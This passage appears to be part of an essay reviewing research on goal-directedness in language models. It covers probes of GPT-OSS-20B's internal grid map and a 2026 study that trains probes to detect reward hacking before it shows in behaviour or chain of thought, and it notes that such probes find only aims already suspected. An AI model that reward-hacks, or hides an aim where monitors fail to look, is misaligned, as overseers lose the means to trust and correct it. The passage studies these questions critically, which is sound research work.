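*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness*, an essay that had appeared by March 2021, proposes looking inside the agent, and calls it *mechanistically* goal-directed if its workings can be separated into a goal and a process that pursues it. For example, a program that solves mazes might search through the possible routes or follow a good set of rules of thumb. A reader commented that these two programs would behave differently in some mazes, though not in any that anyone had tried. If so, an observer who knew how the program worked could predict the results of tests nobody has run.

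In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave the language model GPT-OSS-20B a complete text map of a grid and asked it to move to a goal square one step at a time. Rotating or reflecting the map did not significantly affect its performance.

They then added a key. When the key opened a door on the way to the goal, the model fetched it and reached the goal every time. When there was no door, the model still picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wrong moves took it towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned in training to associate keys with progress in games. Its behaviour resembles that of the agent in the previous section, which collected more keys than it needed.

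The study examined the model's internal workings with *probes*, which are small programs trained to read a particular fact from the numbers a model computes as it works. One kind of probe predicted what was in each square of the grid. It was right about 70 per cent of the time, and it placed the goal, on average, less than two squares from its true position. It was less accurate for walls. Another kind of probe predicted the model's next moves. After the model had reasoned, this probe got the first move right 66 per cent of the time, against 25 per cent for random guessing. Before the reasoning, it got the first five moves right 7 per cent of the time, against 0.1 per cent for random guessing.

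Arghal and colleagues used the first probe to judge the model's moves by its own picture of the grid. Of the moves that were wrong on the real map, an average of 58 per cent were right on the map decoded by the probe, so the model may have been acting sensibly on a false belief. They conclude that many of the model's failures came from an imprecise map rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

The evidence for this is suggestive but limited. An inaccurate map will make some mistakes look right by chance, and the real map still predicted the model's moves better overall, at about 87 per cent against 82.5 per cent for the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues attribute the difference to reducing the probe's uncertain guesses to one position for the model and one for the goal. When they allowed several candidate positions, more of the moves fitted, but at least part of that improvement may be because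 the extra positions let more moves count as right.

A more basic problem with calling this evidence of a goal is that the prompt identified the goal square, and a model that understood the prompt would probably represent that square even if its task were to avoid it. Showing that the model was aiming at the square would require changing the representation and checking whether the model went somewhere else. Arghal and colleagues tried this by replacing some of the model's internal numbers with those from a grid in which the goal or the model was in a different place. The model's choices changed only when they did this in all its layers at once, and only at certain points in the text. Changing a single layer at the points where their probes had read the map had no effect. They therefore found information about the goal at those points but did not show that the model used it there to choose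 its moves.

*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) studies *reward hacking*, a tendency developers do not want, in which a model learns to earn reward by exploiting flaws in how its answers are scored. The researchers trained probes to detect three components of this tendency before the model gave its answer. Given one example with a component and one without, the best probes ranked the two correctly between 85 and 90 per cent of the time. The signals appeared during training before the model began to exploit the scoring regularly, and they were often present when the model had not mentioned the tendency in its chain of thought.

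An observer with such probes could suspect an unwanted aim before it showed in the model's behaviour, which none of the behavioural measures allows. But the researchers had decided in advance which three components to look for, and trained the probes on examples they had labelled using statements elicited from the model. The probes therefore test for an aim that someone already suspects, and there is no reason to expect them to detect an entirely different one.
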